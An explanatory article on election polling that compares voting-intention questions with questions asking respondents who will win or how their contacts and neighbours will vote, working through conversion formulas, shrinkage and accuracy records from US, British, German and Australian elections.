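# Asking Voters How Others Will Vote: Prediction Questions in Polls and Their Value as Election Forecasts

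## The questions and what each one measures

Almost every election poll includes a voting-intention question, which asks respondents how they will vote. The percentages in news reports come from the answers to this question. Some polls also include prediction questions, which ask what other voters will do. A winner question asks who will win the election; political scientists also call it the vote-expectation question, or citizen forecasting. A social-circle question asks what share of the respondent's contacts will vote for each candidate. A neighbour question asks how people in the respondent's neighbourhood will vote.

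American surveys with winner questions go back to 1932, the first year covered in *Accuracy of Vote Expectation Surveys in Forecasting Elections* (Graefe, 2014). Journalists have mostly ignored the answers, although winner questions have often forecast elections better than intention questions.

### Four wordings

The American National Election Studies (ANES), an academic survey, has asked both an intention question and a winner question in presidential elections since 1952. *Forecasting Elections* (Rothschild and Wolfers, 2012) compares the two using ANES data and gives the first two wordings below. *Asking about social circles improves election predictions* (Galesic, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues, 2018) reports how Americans answered the third before the 2016 election. The polling firm YouGov asked the fourth in swing states in 2024 for a client who was betting on the result.

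| Question | Wording | What the respondent must know | Form of the answer | What the answers estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voting intention | "Who do you think you will vote for in the election for President?" | Her own mind | One candidate | The share of voters who now favour each candidate |
| Winner | "Who do you think will be elected President in November?" | Something about how everyone else will vote | One candidate | The share of people who expect each candidate to win |
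| Social circle | Among the contacts she expects to turn out, "what percentage do you think will vote for Clinton, Trump, or someone else?" | How the people she talks to will vote | Percentages | The average make-up of respondents' circles |
| Neighbour | "What percentage of votes cast in your neighborhood" will go to Harris, and what percentage to Trump | How the people around her home will vote | Percentages | The average make-up of respondents' neighbourhoods |

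The intention question requires the least knowledge from respondents, and pollsters vary its wording a good deal. The most common version is "If the election were held today, who would you vote for?" In the last week of October 2024, The Economist/YouGov (2024) needed two wordings, one for people who planned to vote and one for people who already had. The USC Dornsife/LA Times poll of 2016, one of the two American polls that Galesic and colleagues analysed, instead asked for probabilities, as in "what is the percent chance that you will vote for Clinton?" Someone who is certain to vote and answers 60 percent counts as 0.6 of a Clinton vote, so a person who leans toward Clinton counts for less than a loyalist.

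A winner question takes more knowledge to answer than an intention question, although a respondent who has none can still guess. Rothschild and Wolfers point out that she at least knows her own intention. She may also know how her friends and family lean, how likely they are to vote, and how firm their intentions are. Published polls also inform answers. People whom an intention question misses can answer a winner question too. Graefe (2014), in *Asking voters who they think will win*, lists those who won't vote, won't reveal their vote or haven't decided.

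The share of respondents who expect a candidate to win measures how widely people believe that candidate is ahead, which is related to the size of the lead but is a different quantity. In 1964, 91 percent of ANES respondents who named one of the two main candidates expected Lyndon Johnson to beat Barry Goldwater, but Johnson took 61 percent of the votes cast for the two. The forecasting project PollyVote therefore uses an equation fitted to past elections to convert the answers into vote shares (*US 2024 -> Expectations*).

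Winner questions can yield state predictions as well as national ones. In ten election years the ANES also asked, "Which candidate for President do you think will carry this state?" Galesic and colleagues also criticize winner questions for yielding only national predictions, but that is true only of the usual wording.

The social-circle question avoids the conversion problem because respondents answer in vote shares. Galesic and colleagues define the circle as friends, family, colleagues and other acquaintances, aged 18 or older, with whom the respondent has communicated at least briefly in the past month. They ask what percentage of those people will vote, and how the voters among them will split. To estimate a candidate's share, they multiply each respondent's turnout figure by her figure for the candidate, average the products, and divide by the average turnout figure. If one respondent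 expects 90 percent of her contacts to vote and 60 percent of those voters to choose Clinton, while another gives 50 and 40 percent, the products are 0.54 and 0.20 and the turnout figures are 0.9 and 0.5. Clinton's estimated share is then 0.74/1.4, or 53 percent. A plain average of 60 and 40 would give 50 percent, because it doesn't give the first circle more weight for its higher expected turnout.

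Even if every report is perfectly accurate, the result isn't quite the electorate's vote share, because someone with forty contacts can be counted in forty respondents' answers and a recluse in one or none. Palermo, Brugnoli and colleagues (2025), in *Network topology effects on the social circle polls*, simulated such polls on artificial networks of voters and found that the estimate depends on who is connected to whom and can be biased as a result.

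The format of the answer also matters. In 2022 the Marist College poll asked people to think of their friends, family and coworkers and, according to a later account, asked, "Who are they going to vote for?" This seems to require a single answer even from people whose contacts are split. The statistician Andrew Gelman, who discusses the Marist question in *Polling by asking people about their neighbors* (2024), had imagined a six-step scale from "all or almost all will vote for Republicans" to the Democratic equivalent.

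The neighbour question asks about the least clearly defined group of the four. A respondent may not have discussed the election with any of her neighbours, and then has to go by yard signs, the look of the area or how it voted last time. The question also does not define where the neighbourhood ends. YouGov compared the answers with the actual vote in each respondent's ZIP code area, and noted as a significant limitation that people may have a quite different area in mind when asked about their neighbourhood.

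### Why polls miss

Some of every poll's error is luck. Sampling error is the chance error from asking only some voters, and it shrinks as the sample grows. If a fraction *p* of the electorate favours a candidate and a pollster interviews *n* people at random, the sample share will typically land about one standard error away from *p*, where

standard error = √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

In an even race, *p* is 0.5 and the formula reduces to 1/(2√*n*). For 1,000 respondents that gives 1/(2 × 31.6) = 0.016, or 1.6 percentage points. About two polls in three fall within one standard error of the truth, and about nineteen in twenty within two. For 38 respondents, the average size of the state samples that Rothschild and Wolfers took from the ANES, the standard error is 8 points. A candidate with half of a state's votes could easily poll 42 or 58 percent in a sample that small. Because the formula divides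 by √*n*, halving the error takes four times as many interviews.

The formula also assumes that the pollster draws each person independently. The ANES interviews people in a few places per state, and people who live near one another tend to vote alike, so its state samples have more chance error than the formula gives.

Sampling error can mislead even when a poll asks people how they have already voted. After the 1960 election, 48.4 percent of the ANES sample said they had voted for John Kennedy, who had won 50.1 percent of the two-party vote. With 716 respondents, the standard error is 1.9 points, so sampling error alone could explain the 1.7-point gap.

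Rothschild and Wolfers treat the share in an intention poll as the sum of the final vote share, a constant lean in the survey, the change in opinion between the interview and election day, and sampling error. Only the sampling error depends on the sample size. They found that the ANES had a constant lean towards the Democrats.

The hardest of these errors to correct is nonresponse bias, which arises when supporters of one side answer polls less often. Response rates are now very low. In the 2016 GfK poll, the other American poll in Galesic and colleagues' study, the cumulative response rate was 4.6 percent. Suppose that in a tied race 5.0 percent of one candidate's supporters respond and 4.2 percent of the other's. The poll would show a 54–46 lead, whether it had a thousand respondents or a million. Pollsters weight their samples to match the population on characteristics such as age, sex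 and education, but this helps only to the extent that respondents vote like nonrespondents of the same kind.

The 1936 *Literary Digest* poll is the classic example of a huge sample producing a bad forecast. According to History Matters, a history site, the magazine received more than two million postcards and forecast that the Republican Alfred Landon would win 57 percent of the vote. By the formula above, the standard error on two million answers is less than a twentieth of a percentage point, but the forecast was off by nearly 20 points, and Franklin Roosevelt won 46 of the 48 states. *“President” Landon and the 1936 Literary Digest Poll* (Lusinchi, 2012) recounts the prevailing explanation, which is that the magazine took its names from lists of telephone and car owners, who were richer than the average voter.

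Poor lists alone can't explain bad mail polls, though. In 1896 the *Chicago Record* had local postmasters in Illinois and eleven other states hand postcards to voters in alphabetical order until they had given out each area's quota. This avoided the *Digest*'s list problem, yet Shenandoah University (2017) calls the results "fantastical". A mail poll counts only the people who return the card, so nonresponse is a likely cause.

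Misreporting occurs when a pollster reaches the right people but they give wrong answers. They may be embarrassed by their candidate, or by not voting. In 2016 respondents' own answers implied a turnout of 76.5 percent in the GfK poll and 80.4 percent in the USC poll, while actual turnout was about 55 percent. Some of that gap probably comes from nonresponse, since people who join survey panels are also more likely to vote. On the choice of candidate, Gelman sees no reason to expect systematic misreporting and considers unequal nonresponse the main concern. Whether the error comes from misreporting or nonresponse matters for prediction questions, because asking about other people might avoid a respondent's embarrassment without correcting for the people who don't respond.

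Other respondents answer truthfully but later change their minds. About a month before the 1980 election, 49.5 percent of the ANES respondents choosing between Ronald Reagan and Jimmy Carter intended to vote for Reagan. After the election, 56.5 percent reported having voted for him, and his actual share was 55.3 percent. The pre-election figure was more than three standard errors below the result, a gap too large to attribute to chance.

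### Scoring a forecast

To compare polls with results, researchers usually use the two-party vote share, which leaves out minor candidates and gives a candidate's votes as a share of the votes cast for the two main candidates. In 2016 Hillary Clinton won 48.2 percent of all votes and Donald Trump won 46.1 percent, so Clinton's two-party share was 48.2/(48.2 + 46.1), or 51.1 percent. An error of one point in this share is an error of two points in the lead.

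Two summary measures recur in this literature. The mean absolute error is the average size of the misses, ignoring their direction. The root mean squared error is the square root of the average squared miss, so it penalises large misses more heavily. The ANES intention figures for the winner in three successive elections show the difference:

| Election | Intended to vote for the winner | Winner's two-party share | Miss |
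|---|---|---|---|
| 1984 (Reagan) | 59.8 | 59.2 | +0.6 |
| 1988 (Bush) | 53.1 | 53.9 | −0.8 |
| 1992 (Clinton) | 60.8 | 53.5 | +7.3 |

The mean absolute error is (0.6 + 0.8 + 7.3)/3 = 2.9 points. The root mean squared error is √((0.36 + 0.64 + 53.29)/3) = 4.3 points. If all three misses had been 2.9 points, both measures would be 2.9. A root mean squared error well above the mean absolute error is a sign that a few large misses account for most of the error.

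### Predictors, pollsters and forecasts

Informal counts of how people meant to vote, known as straw votes, go back to 1824 in the United States. Asking well-placed people to predict the result was a respectable rival method. Claude Robinson's *Straw Votes* (1932), a study of election prediction, opens with chapters on the politician and the newspaperman as predictors. In 1928 the trade weekly *Editor & Publisher* polled the executives of 925 newspapers. Their combined prediction, reported in TIME's *Political Notes*, gave Herbert Hoover 16.3 million votes to Al Smith's 12.9 million, a two-party share of about 56 percent. Hoover won with nearly 59 percent, so the executives picked the right winner but underestimated his margin.

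Party officials were less dependable. During the 1936 campaign, TIME printed their forecasts next to the new interview polls. The Republican John Hamilton predicted a landslide for Landon. The Democrat James Farley gave Roosevelt every state except Maine and Vermont, which was the exact result. His forecast was more accurate than Archibald Crossley's poll, which had Landon leading in ten states. But Farley's accuracy probably didn't come from a method, since both men predicted a landslide for their own side. *The Predictive Ability of Voters*, which S. P. Hayes Jr. published the same year in the *Journal of Social Psychology*, was an early academic study of how well ordinary voters predict elections.

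After the *Digest*'s failure, polls by George Gallup, Elmo Roper and Crossley took over. They interviewed small samples chosen to resemble the electorate and asked people how they themselves would vote. The historian Sarah Igo writes that Gallup and Roper presented this as a service to both science and democracy. Voting intention has been the standard question ever since.

A poll is a snapshot of opinion on the day of the interview. To turn it into a forecast of the election, a pollster has to assume something about who will turn out, what the undecided will do and whether minds will change. Gallup drew this distinction in 1940, when his data gave Roosevelt 52 percent, with an allowance of 4 points for error. TIME reported that he wrote the day before the vote that he did not believe the data "justify a prediction of the outcome of ...". His figure turned out to be within 3 points of the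 result. Some pollsters still prefer not to forecast, including YouGov's researchers, who hold that the purpose of polling is not to predict election outcomes.

A winner question is about election day, so the respondent herself makes the assumptions needed for a forecast. Social-circle and neighbour questions fall in between because they refer to future votes, but the answers rest mostly on what friends and neighbours are saying now. These differences affect how fairly the questions' accuracy can be compared. An intention poll may accurately measure voters' intentions in September but miss the result because some voters change their minds in October. A respondent who names a winner in September can allow for such changes, so a wrong answer is a forecasting error.

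## Turning "who will win" into a vote share

Before the 2008 election, 65.7 percent of ANES respondents expected Barack Obama to win, and he took 53.7 percent of the two-party vote. Treating the first figure as a forecast of his vote share would have overstated it by 12 points.

The share of respondents who expect the leading candidate to win is so far above his share of the vote because they name a winner without giving a margin. Someone who thinks Obama will get 51 percent and someone who thinks he will get 60 both answer "Obama". How many people name him depends on how far ahead he is and on how well they can judge his lead. If everybody knew the result, a candidate heading for 50.1 percent of the vote would have 100 percent of respondents expecting him to win. That figure would be about 50 percent if everybody were guessing, even in a landslide. To convert the answers into votes, a forecaster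 has to estimate where real voters fall between those extremes.

### The curve

Rothschild and Wolfers start with a single respondent. A candidate is going to get a share *v* of the two-party vote, and the respondent has an impression of that share, which is wrong by some random amount:

impression = *v* + error

The errors follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) with an average of zero and a standard deviation of *s*. She names this candidate as the winner if her impression is above one half, and the other candidate if it is below.

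Take a candidate heading for 53 percent, and let *s* be 15 points. The respondent names the wrong winner only if her error is worse than −3 points, which is 0.2 standard deviations below zero. On a bell curve 42 percent of errors fall below that point, so 42 percent of respondents name the loser and 58 percent name the winner. In general, the proportion *x* who expect the candidate to win is

*x* = Φ((*v* − 0.5)/*s*),

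where Φ(*z*) is the proportion of a bell curve that lies to the left of a point *z* standard deviations above its centre.

The remaining unknown, *s*, can't be observed directly. There have been too few presidential elections to estimate it well from national results, so Rothschild and Wolfers used the ANES question about who would carry the respondent's own state, with 11,548 respondents in 311 state races between 1952 and 2004. They ran a probit regression, which uses the same bell curve to relate a yes-or-no outcome (whether a respondent expected the Democrat to carry the state) to a number (the Democrat's vote share minus one half). The coefficient, which estimates 1/*s*, was 6.661, so *s* is estimated at 0.150, with a standard error of 0.009.

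An *s* of 15 points is large. In a tied state, about one respondent in three would have an impression outside the range from 35 to 65 percent. Rothschild and Wolfers call the typical respondent "quite uninformed" about the result, though some of the error arises because voters can change their minds between the interview and election day. They also translate *s* into the number of friends a respondent has in effect polled. The model gives every respondent in every election the same *s*, which can't be right, since a county party chair surely has a more accurate impression of the race than someone who never follows the news. Rothschild and Wolfers accept this simplification because, they argue, it can only make the winner question look less accurate than it could be.

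With *s* in hand, they turn the formula around:

*v* = 0.5 + 0.15 × Φ⁻¹(*x*)

Φ⁻¹ converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. Suppose 60 percent of respondents expect a candidate to win. Sixty percent of a bell curve lies to the left of the point 0.253 standard deviations above the centre. Multiplying 0.253 by 0.15 gives 0.038, so the implied vote share is 50 + 3.8 = 53.8 percent. If 65 percent expect the candidate to win, the implied share is 55.8 percent.

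The curve steepens towards the ends. Going from 50 to 60 percent expecting a win adds 3.8 points to the vote share, while going from 80 to 90 adds 6.6. A few respondents can therefore change the forecast a lot in a lopsided sample. If the sample is unanimous, the formula has no finite answer, because no finite number of standard deviations covers 100 percent of a bell curve. Samples were unanimous in 22 of the 311 races. Rothschild and Wolfers put in 20 or 80 percent for those, a choice they admit was somewhat arbitrary.

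### Shrinkage

The curve would be the right conversion if the pollster knew what the whole population expected. With an average of 38 respondents per state, the ANES samples are a long way from that. A sample that shows a candidate far ahead has usually had some luck in the candidate's favour, and the election tends to be closer than the poll. Rothschild and Wolfers correct for this by pulling each figure toward the historical average:

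forecast = average + *k* × (poll − lean − average)

The factor *k* is the variance of the true figure from race to race, divided by that variance plus the variance of the polling error. It ranges from 0, when polls are pure noise and the forecaster should use the average instead, to 1, when polls are perfect and their figure needs no adjustment.

For the intention question, the average Democratic share was 46.8 percent, the lean was 3.1 points towards the Democrats and *k* averaged 0.33. So if 60 percent of a typical state sample intended to vote Democratic, a 20-point lead, the forecast would be nearly tied, at 46.8 + 0.33 × (60 − 3.1 − 46.8), or 50.1 percent. *k* ranged from 0.03 in a state with one respondent to 0.48 in a state with 191. It would reach only 0.52 with an unlimited sample, because late changes of mind and the clustering of ANES interviews would remain.

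Rothschild and Wolfers shrink the winner answers in the same way and then apply the curve. They estimate that on average 42.7 percent of a state's population expected the Democrat to carry it, and that samples overstated this share by 4.3 points. The shrinkage factor *k* averaged 0.65. If 60 percent of a typical sample expects the Democrat to win, the shrunken figure is 42.7 + 0.65 × (60 − 4.3 − 42.7), or about 51 percent, which the curve turns into 50.4 percent of the vote. Without shrinkage, the curve would give 53.8 percent. Shrinkage also produces moderate forecasts from unanimous samples. With a *k* of 0.4, within the range they found, a sample in which everyone expects the Democrat to win yields a forecast of about 55 percent.

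The two factors mean that roughly two-thirds of the deviation in an unusual intention figure was noise, compared with about one-third for an unusual winner figure. Both questions went to the same people, so sample size can't explain the gap. The true winner figures simply vary more between states. If the Democrat gets 50 percent of the vote in one state and 55 percent in another, the true intention figures differ by 5 points, but on the curve the share expecting her to win rises from 50 percent to 63. Sampling error with 38 respondents is about 8 points for either question, so the 13-point difference is much easier to detect.

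The 0.65 depends more on the model than the 0.33 does, however. Election results show how a whole state voted, but there is no such record of what a whole state expected, so Rothschild and Wolfers used the curve to calculate that from the result. Any error in the curve therefore affects the 0.65. Both factors also apply to small state samples, and a national poll of 1,000 people has much less sampling error to correct for.

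### Graefe's equation for national polls

National winner questions have a simpler conversion. Graefe fitted a straight line to 217 American surveys from 1932 to 2012, and PollyVote has since updated the line with the 2016 and 2020 elections:

*V* = 41.4 + 15.9 × *E*

*V* is the incumbent party's share of the two-party popular vote, in percent. *E* is the number of respondents who expect the incumbent party's candidate to win, divided by the number who expect either main party's candidate to win. The incumbent party is the one that holds the White House, whether or not the president is running, so in 2008 *E* was the share expecting John McCain to win.

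If 60 percent of respondents expect the incumbent party to win, *V* is 41.4 + 15.9 × 0.6, or 50.9 percent. If 60 percent expect the other party to win, *E* is 0.4, and the equation gives the incumbent party 47.8 percent and its opponent 52.2. The same 60 percent therefore gives a challenger a higher forecast than an incumbent party. The equation puts the incumbent party ahead only if more than about 54 percent of respondents expect it to win.

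| Share expecting the candidate to win | Rothschild and Wolfers's curve, before shrinkage | Graefe's equation, incumbent party | Graefe's equation, other party |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55 | 51.9 | 50.1 | 51.4 |
| 60 | 53.8 | 50.9 | 52.2 |
| 75 | 60.1 | 53.3 | 54.6 |
| 90 | 69.2 | 55.7 | 57.0 |

The gap is small in close races and very large in lopsided ones. Much of it comes from the difference between state and national races. In 1996, 89.6 percent of ANES respondents expected Bill Clinton to beat Bob Dole nationally, and he won 54.7 percent of the vote. On the curve, that vote share corresponds to only 62 percent expecting a win. People evidently judge the national race much more accurately than *s* = 0.15 implies, probably in part because they read national polls. When people judge a race accurately, nearly all of them expect a candidate with even a modest lead to win, so each extra point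 of *E* should add less to the estimated vote share.

The direction of the fit also affects the estimate. Rothschild and Wolfers's curve starts from a known vote share and estimates how many people would expect a win, so the noise in a real sample has to be removed separately, by shrinkage. Graefe's regression instead estimates the result that has typically followed a given *E*. Bad samples, late swings and years when the public misjudged the race have already flattened its line, which has the same kind of effect as shrinkage. When 60 percent expect a win, Rothschild and Wolfers's method gives a vote share of 50.4 percent after shrinkage and Graefe's gives 50.9. The two figures are close partly by coincidence, because the first includes a correction for the ANES's Democratic lean.

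Graefe's equation is the better tool for a national poll, but its 217 surveys cover at most 21 elections, and all surveys from one campaign share a single result. The pollsters also worded the question differently. Graefe (2015), in *Accuracy gains of adding vote expectation surveys to a combined forecast*, quotes a 2008 question in which Gallup told respondents to set aside their own preference and be as objective as possible. The ANES wording has no such instruction.

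The line also limits the incumbent party's predicted vote to between 41.4 percent, if nobody expects it to win, and 57.3 percent, if everybody does. PollyVote justifies these limits by citing the political scientist James Campbell's remark that a party can count on about 40 percent and won't get more than about 60. But the ceiling is too low, since Eisenhower in 1956, Johnson in 1964, Nixon in 1972 and Reagan in 1984 all won more than 57.3 percent as incumbents. The flat slope also accounts for some of the forecasts' steadiness. Graefe reports that during the last 100 days of the 2012 campaign, intention polls ranged from a 3-point lead for Mitt Romney to an 18-point lead for Obama, while forecasts from winner questions stayed between Obama leads of one and six points. Under the updated equation, the share of people expecting an Obama win could go from 57 to 73 percent without moving the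 forecast outside that range.

A curve or line can't recover the margin from answers that don't contain it. About nine respondents in ten expected a win for Johnson in 1964 and for Clinton in 1996, but Johnson won the two-party vote by 23 points and Clinton by 9. Pollsters can avoid this problem by asking people to predict vote shares. Quek and Sances (2015), in *Closeness Counts*, found that respondents can do this sensibly, and that winner questions greatly exaggerate the partisan bias in people's forecasts. For example, a Democrat who expects her candidate to get 51 percent and a Republican who expects the same candidate to get 49 differ by only two points, but they would give opposite answers to a winner question.

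### Parties, coalitions and seats

Both conversions assume two candidates, one of whom must get more than half of the two-party vote. Germany has several parties, and its governments are nearly always coalitions. In *Citizen Forecasts of the 2021 German Election*, Murr and Lewis-Beck used answers to an open question about who would win, in which respondents named a party, a candidate or a coalition. "Winning" was also ambiguous, since a supporter of a small party may count a place in the government as a win. Murr and Lewis-Beck fitted a separate regression for each party, on ten elections at most, and added a term for whether the two biggest parties, the CDU/CSU and the SPD, had been governing together. They couldn't fit one for the AfD, which had existed only since 2013.

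In June 2021, 64 percent of respondents expected the CDU/CSU to win and 3 percent expected the SPD to. The regressions converted these expectations into forecasts of 34 percent of the vote for the CDU/CSU and 21 percent for the SPD. Less than one of the SPD's 21 points came from what respondents expected, and the rest came from the party's history. In September the SPD finished first with nearly 26 percent, and the CDU/CSU took about 24. For coalitions, Murr and Lewis-Beck added the parties' forecast vote shares and checked whether the total passed 50 percent. The CDU/CSU and the Greens fell short at 49. But German parties below 5 percent usually get no seats, so a coalition can win a majority of seats with somewhat less than half the vote, and 49 might well have been enough.

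In Britain, seats decide who governs, and the relation between votes and seats keeps changing. A forecaster who first estimates votes and then converts them into seats can go wrong at either step. In *Vote Expectations versus Vote Intentions*, Murr, Stegmaier and Lewis-Beck skip the vote estimate and regress each party's seat share on answers to the "who will win" question and on its seat share at the previous election. This removes one source of error but makes the forecast depend on the previous election's result. In the surveys before Labour's 1997 landslide, the model missed the parties' seat shares by 12 points on average. The same model using vote intentions missed by 11, so the error probably came more from the model than from the question.

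The United States has a version of the same problem, because the winner question is about who will become president, while Graefe's equation forecasts the popular vote. In 2000 Al Gore, the incumbent party's candidate, won more votes than George W. Bush but lost the presidency, and each respondent who correctly answered "Bush" lowered the forecast of Gore's vote.

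## How winner questions have done against election results

In the record that Rothschild and Wolfers compiled, most ANES respondents expected the candidate who took office to win in 12 of the 15 presidential elections from 1952 to 2008, and most intended to vote for him in 11. The majority answer to both questions was the loser in 1960, 1980 and 2000. The majorities differed only in 2004, when 67.9 percent expected George W. Bush to beat John Kerry but just 49.2 percent intended to vote for him. A difference of one election is weak evidence that the expectation question forecasts better.

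In *Citizen Forecasting* (1989), Lewis-Beck and Skalaban found that 69 percent of ANES respondents had named the right winner over eight elections. Lewis-Beck and Tien extended the count to eleven elections, from 1956 to 1996, in *Voters as Forecasters* (1999). According to *Lessons Learned*, by Thompson-Collart, Cadieux and colleagues, the winner question and intention polls each predicted the winner in nine of the eleven, with similar errors in vote share. Murr and colleagues point out that the winner question was asked much further ahead of the election, so the comparison somewhat favors the intention polls.

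### Small samples in 345 state races

The ANES state races that Rothschild and Wolfers used to fit their curve give a much larger test. Including 2008, they cover 345 races in ten election years, with 13,208 respondents, an average of 38 per race. A question was counted as right in a race if most of the state's respondents named the candidate who won the state, and as half right if they split evenly.

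The winner question was right in 279 races (80.9 percent) and the intention question in 239 (69.3 percent). The winner question did better in eight of the ten years, tied in 2008, and did worse only in 1972, by one state, Minnesota. The gap was widest in 1988, when the winner question was right in 88 percent of states and the intention question in 57 percent.

The paper gives two counts of the races in which the two questions disagreed. The introduction says there were 77, of which the winner question got 60 right, while the body says there were 76, of which it got about 58 right. The count of 76 fits the overall totals. It leaves 18 races that the other question got right, so the winner question leads by 40, which matches the difference between their totals of 279 and 239 correct races. By either count, the winner question was right in more than three-quarters of the disagreements.

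Rothschild and Wolfers also scored respondents' reports, after the election, of how they had voted. By then nobody was undecided or could still switch sides, yet these reports matched the state's winner in only 70.4 percent of races, hardly better than the intentions of a month earlier and much worse than the winner question. The intention question's errors must therefore have come mainly from who happened to be in the sample, along with the ANES's lean towards the Democrats, rather than from people changing their minds.

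The errors in vote share depend heavily on how the forecaster treats such samples. The table gives these errors in points of the two-party vote for the 311 races before 2008.

| | Intention question | Winner question |
|---|---|---|
| Root mean squared error, raw | 15.1 | 8.9 |
| Root mean squared error, after shrinkage | 7.6 | 6.0 |
| Mean absolute error, raw | 11.5 | 6.7 |
| Mean absolute error, after shrinkage | 5.6 | 4.2 |
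| Races called correctly, raw | 213 | 253 |
| Races called correctly, after shrinkage | 231 | 260 |

The correlations in the paper imply that a forecaster who took the raw intention figures at face value would have missed by 15 points, against about 9 for one who ignored the polls and put every state at the historical average. Shrinking the estimates from the small intention samples and correcting for their Democratic lean cuts the intention error in half. These adjustments also reduce the winner question's advantage, from 41 percent less error to 21 percent less.

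Even with unlimited samples, the shrinkage factor for intentions would reach only 0.52. By the same arithmetic as before, that would leave an error of about 6.5 points, slightly more than the winner question's 6.0 with its actual samples. But part of that error comes from the clustering of ANES interviews. A state poll that sampled people at random from the whole state would avoid this clustering, so 6.5 is probably too high for ordinary polls.

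The 2008 data were kept out of the estimation to use as a test. In the 34 states surveyed that year, forecasts based on the winner question missed by 8.5 points and those based on voting intentions missed by 9.4, a difference that chance could easily produce (p = 0.21). The winner-question forecast was closer in 18 states. The raw answers to each question gave the right winner in 26.

### Polls of about a thousand people

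Most published polls sample far more than 38 people, so Rothschild and Wolfers's other dataset is more relevant to them. They searched archives for polls from any country that had asked both questions. Most had samples of around 1,000. In the last 90 days before an election, the winner question was right in 83.4 percent of 338 polls and the intention question in 75.7 percent.

That looks like a general advantage, but their breakdown by type of election, converted back into numbers of polls, shows how concentrated it is:

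| Polls in the last 90 days | Number of polls | Winner question right | Intention question right |
|---|---|---|---|
| US presidential races | 161 | 144 (89%) | 130 (81%) |
| Australian parliament | 36 | 32 (89%) | 15 (42%) |
| All others | 141 | 106 (75%) | 111 (79%) |
| Total | 338 | 282 (83%) | 256 (76%) |

The 36 Australian polls, which cover only three elections, account for 17 of the winner question's 26 extra correct forecasts. Outside Australia and American presidential races, the intention question did slightly better. The "others" include 47 state polls from 1936, in which the winner question was right in 34 states and the intention question in 38. Roosevelt carried all but two states that year, so nearly all of the winner question's misses must have been in states where people expected Landon to win but Roosevelt did. The intention question also did better in polls on US Senate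 races, though there were only 11 of those.

In American presidential races, winner questions keep their advantage in larger samples. The advantage is 9 points, compared with 12 in the state data, and the 161 polls cover only 19 elections, so many of them are tested against the same result.

Between 90 and 180 days before the election, the winner question's advantage was larger. It was right in 73.6 percent of 91 polls, against 56.0 percent for the intention question. More than 180 days out, it did worse than the intention question, at 47.8 percent against 62.9 percent in 205 polls. Rothschild and Wolfers write that they aren't quite sure why. Australia accounts for this reversal too. It contributed 86 of the 205 polls, all from two elections, and the winner question was right in 21 of them while the intention question was right in 57. In the other 119 polls, the winner question was ahead,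 77 to 72. The poor long-range result could therefore be peculiar to two Australian campaigns.

Rothschild and Wolfers also describe the race for the 2012 Republican nomination. Intention polls at various points had Mitt Romney behind Donald Trump, Rick Perry, Herman Cain, Newt Gingrich and Rick Santorum, but people asked who would win consistently expected Romney to, and he did.

### Britain, 1950 to 2017

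Britain has a longer record for testing forecasts made well before an election. Murr and colleagues collected 449 months between 1950 and 2017 in which pollsters had asked both questions. They fitted their models to the elections up to 1983 to forecast 1987, then added each result before forecasting the next election, through 2017, so no forecast used the result it was predicting. That gave them 230 months of forecasts for eight elections.

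The researchers compared the winner question with six established methods of turning voting intentions into seats. They also ran their own seat-share model twice, once with answers to the winner question and once with voting intentions. Those two runs give the cleanest comparison because only the question differs. Seat errors are in percentage points.

| Election | Months | Right party, winner question (%) | Right party, intentions (%) | Seat error, winner question | Seat error, intentions |
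|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1987 | 42 | 100 | 100 | 0.8 | 1.4 |
| 1992 | 36 | 100 | 100 | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| 1997 | 34 | 15 | 62 | 12 | 11.2 |
| 2001 | 7 | 100 | 100 | 1.5 | 3.3 |
| 2005 | 13 | 100 | 92 | 2.1 | 5.7 |
| 2010 | 46 | 61 | 59 | 2.2 | 2.3 |
| 2015 | 46 | 100 | 37 | 5.0 | 8.6 |
| 2017 | 6 | 100 | 100 | 2.0 | 3.6 |
| All | 230 | 80 | 73 | 3.9 | 4.9 |

The winner question's lead over voting intentions in picking the right party, 80 percent of months against 73, depends on the 2015 election. The model using winner answers had the Conservatives as the largest party throughout the 2010–2015 parliament, while the model using intentions did so in barely a third of the months. Without 2015, the winner question gives the right party in about 74 percent of months and intentions in 82 percent, mainly because the public was slow to expect Tony Blair's victory in 1997. The winner question's advantage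 in predicting seat shares is more consistent. It had the smaller error in six of the eight elections, although in 2010 the difference was a tenth of a point.

Murr and colleagues also report that, in elections where constituency boundaries hadn't changed, the winner question was right in all 137 months, while the intention models were right in 41 to 85 percent. Some of the intention models require unchanged boundaries, so the restriction is reasonable for comparing them, but it drops 1997 and 2010, the only two elections in which the winner question ever gave the wrong party. The intention models all start from the same polls, yet their accuracy varied widely, so the choice of model mattered at least as much as the choice of question.

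The British and Australian figures conflict on timing. In Britain, the winner question was right in 74 percent of months in the fourth year before an election, compared with 59 percent for voting intentions. In the last three months it was right every time, compared with 83 percent for intentions. Intentions did better only in the third quarter before the vote (100 percent to 88) and the fourth (93 percent to 87).

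### The record since 2016

Winner questions gave the wrong president in 2016. The USC poll asked respondents for the percent chance that each candidate would win, and Galesic and colleagues report averages of 53.4 for Clinton, 42.5 for Trump and 4.1 for anyone else. Respondents in the same poll did better when they described their own contacts. Clinton did win the popular vote, and the ANES winner question produced a close forecast of her share. In *Citizen Forecasting 2020*, Murr and Lewis-Beck fitted an equation to the earlier elections and got 52.3 percent of the two-party vote for Clinton, who took 51.1. When they gave each state to the candidate most of its respondents expected to carry it, Clinton had 279 electoral votes instead of the 233 they record for her. The same procedure had given the right president in 2008 and 2012.

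Those forecasts were made after the event. In July 2020 Murr and Lewis-Beck made one in advance, using answers from 2,483 people recruited through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid online tasks. They aimed for at least 30 people in every state. Nationally, 51.3 percent expected Joe Biden to win. The state-by-state answers produced a forecast of 334 electoral votes for Trump and 204 for Biden, but Biden won with 306.

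Some of the state results were badly wrong. Only 42 percent of the Californians in the sample expected Biden to carry California, which he won by 29 points, and 38 percent expected him to carry Connecticut. Murr and Lewis-Beck rechecked the California calculation and found no error. They defended the sample by arguing that a crowd doesn't have to be representative if its members do better than chance. That is true, but these respondents evidently didn't do better than chance in several states. Later tallies were no better. A week before the vote, an LSE article (2020) put the survey's raw result at 320 to 218 electoral votes for Trump.

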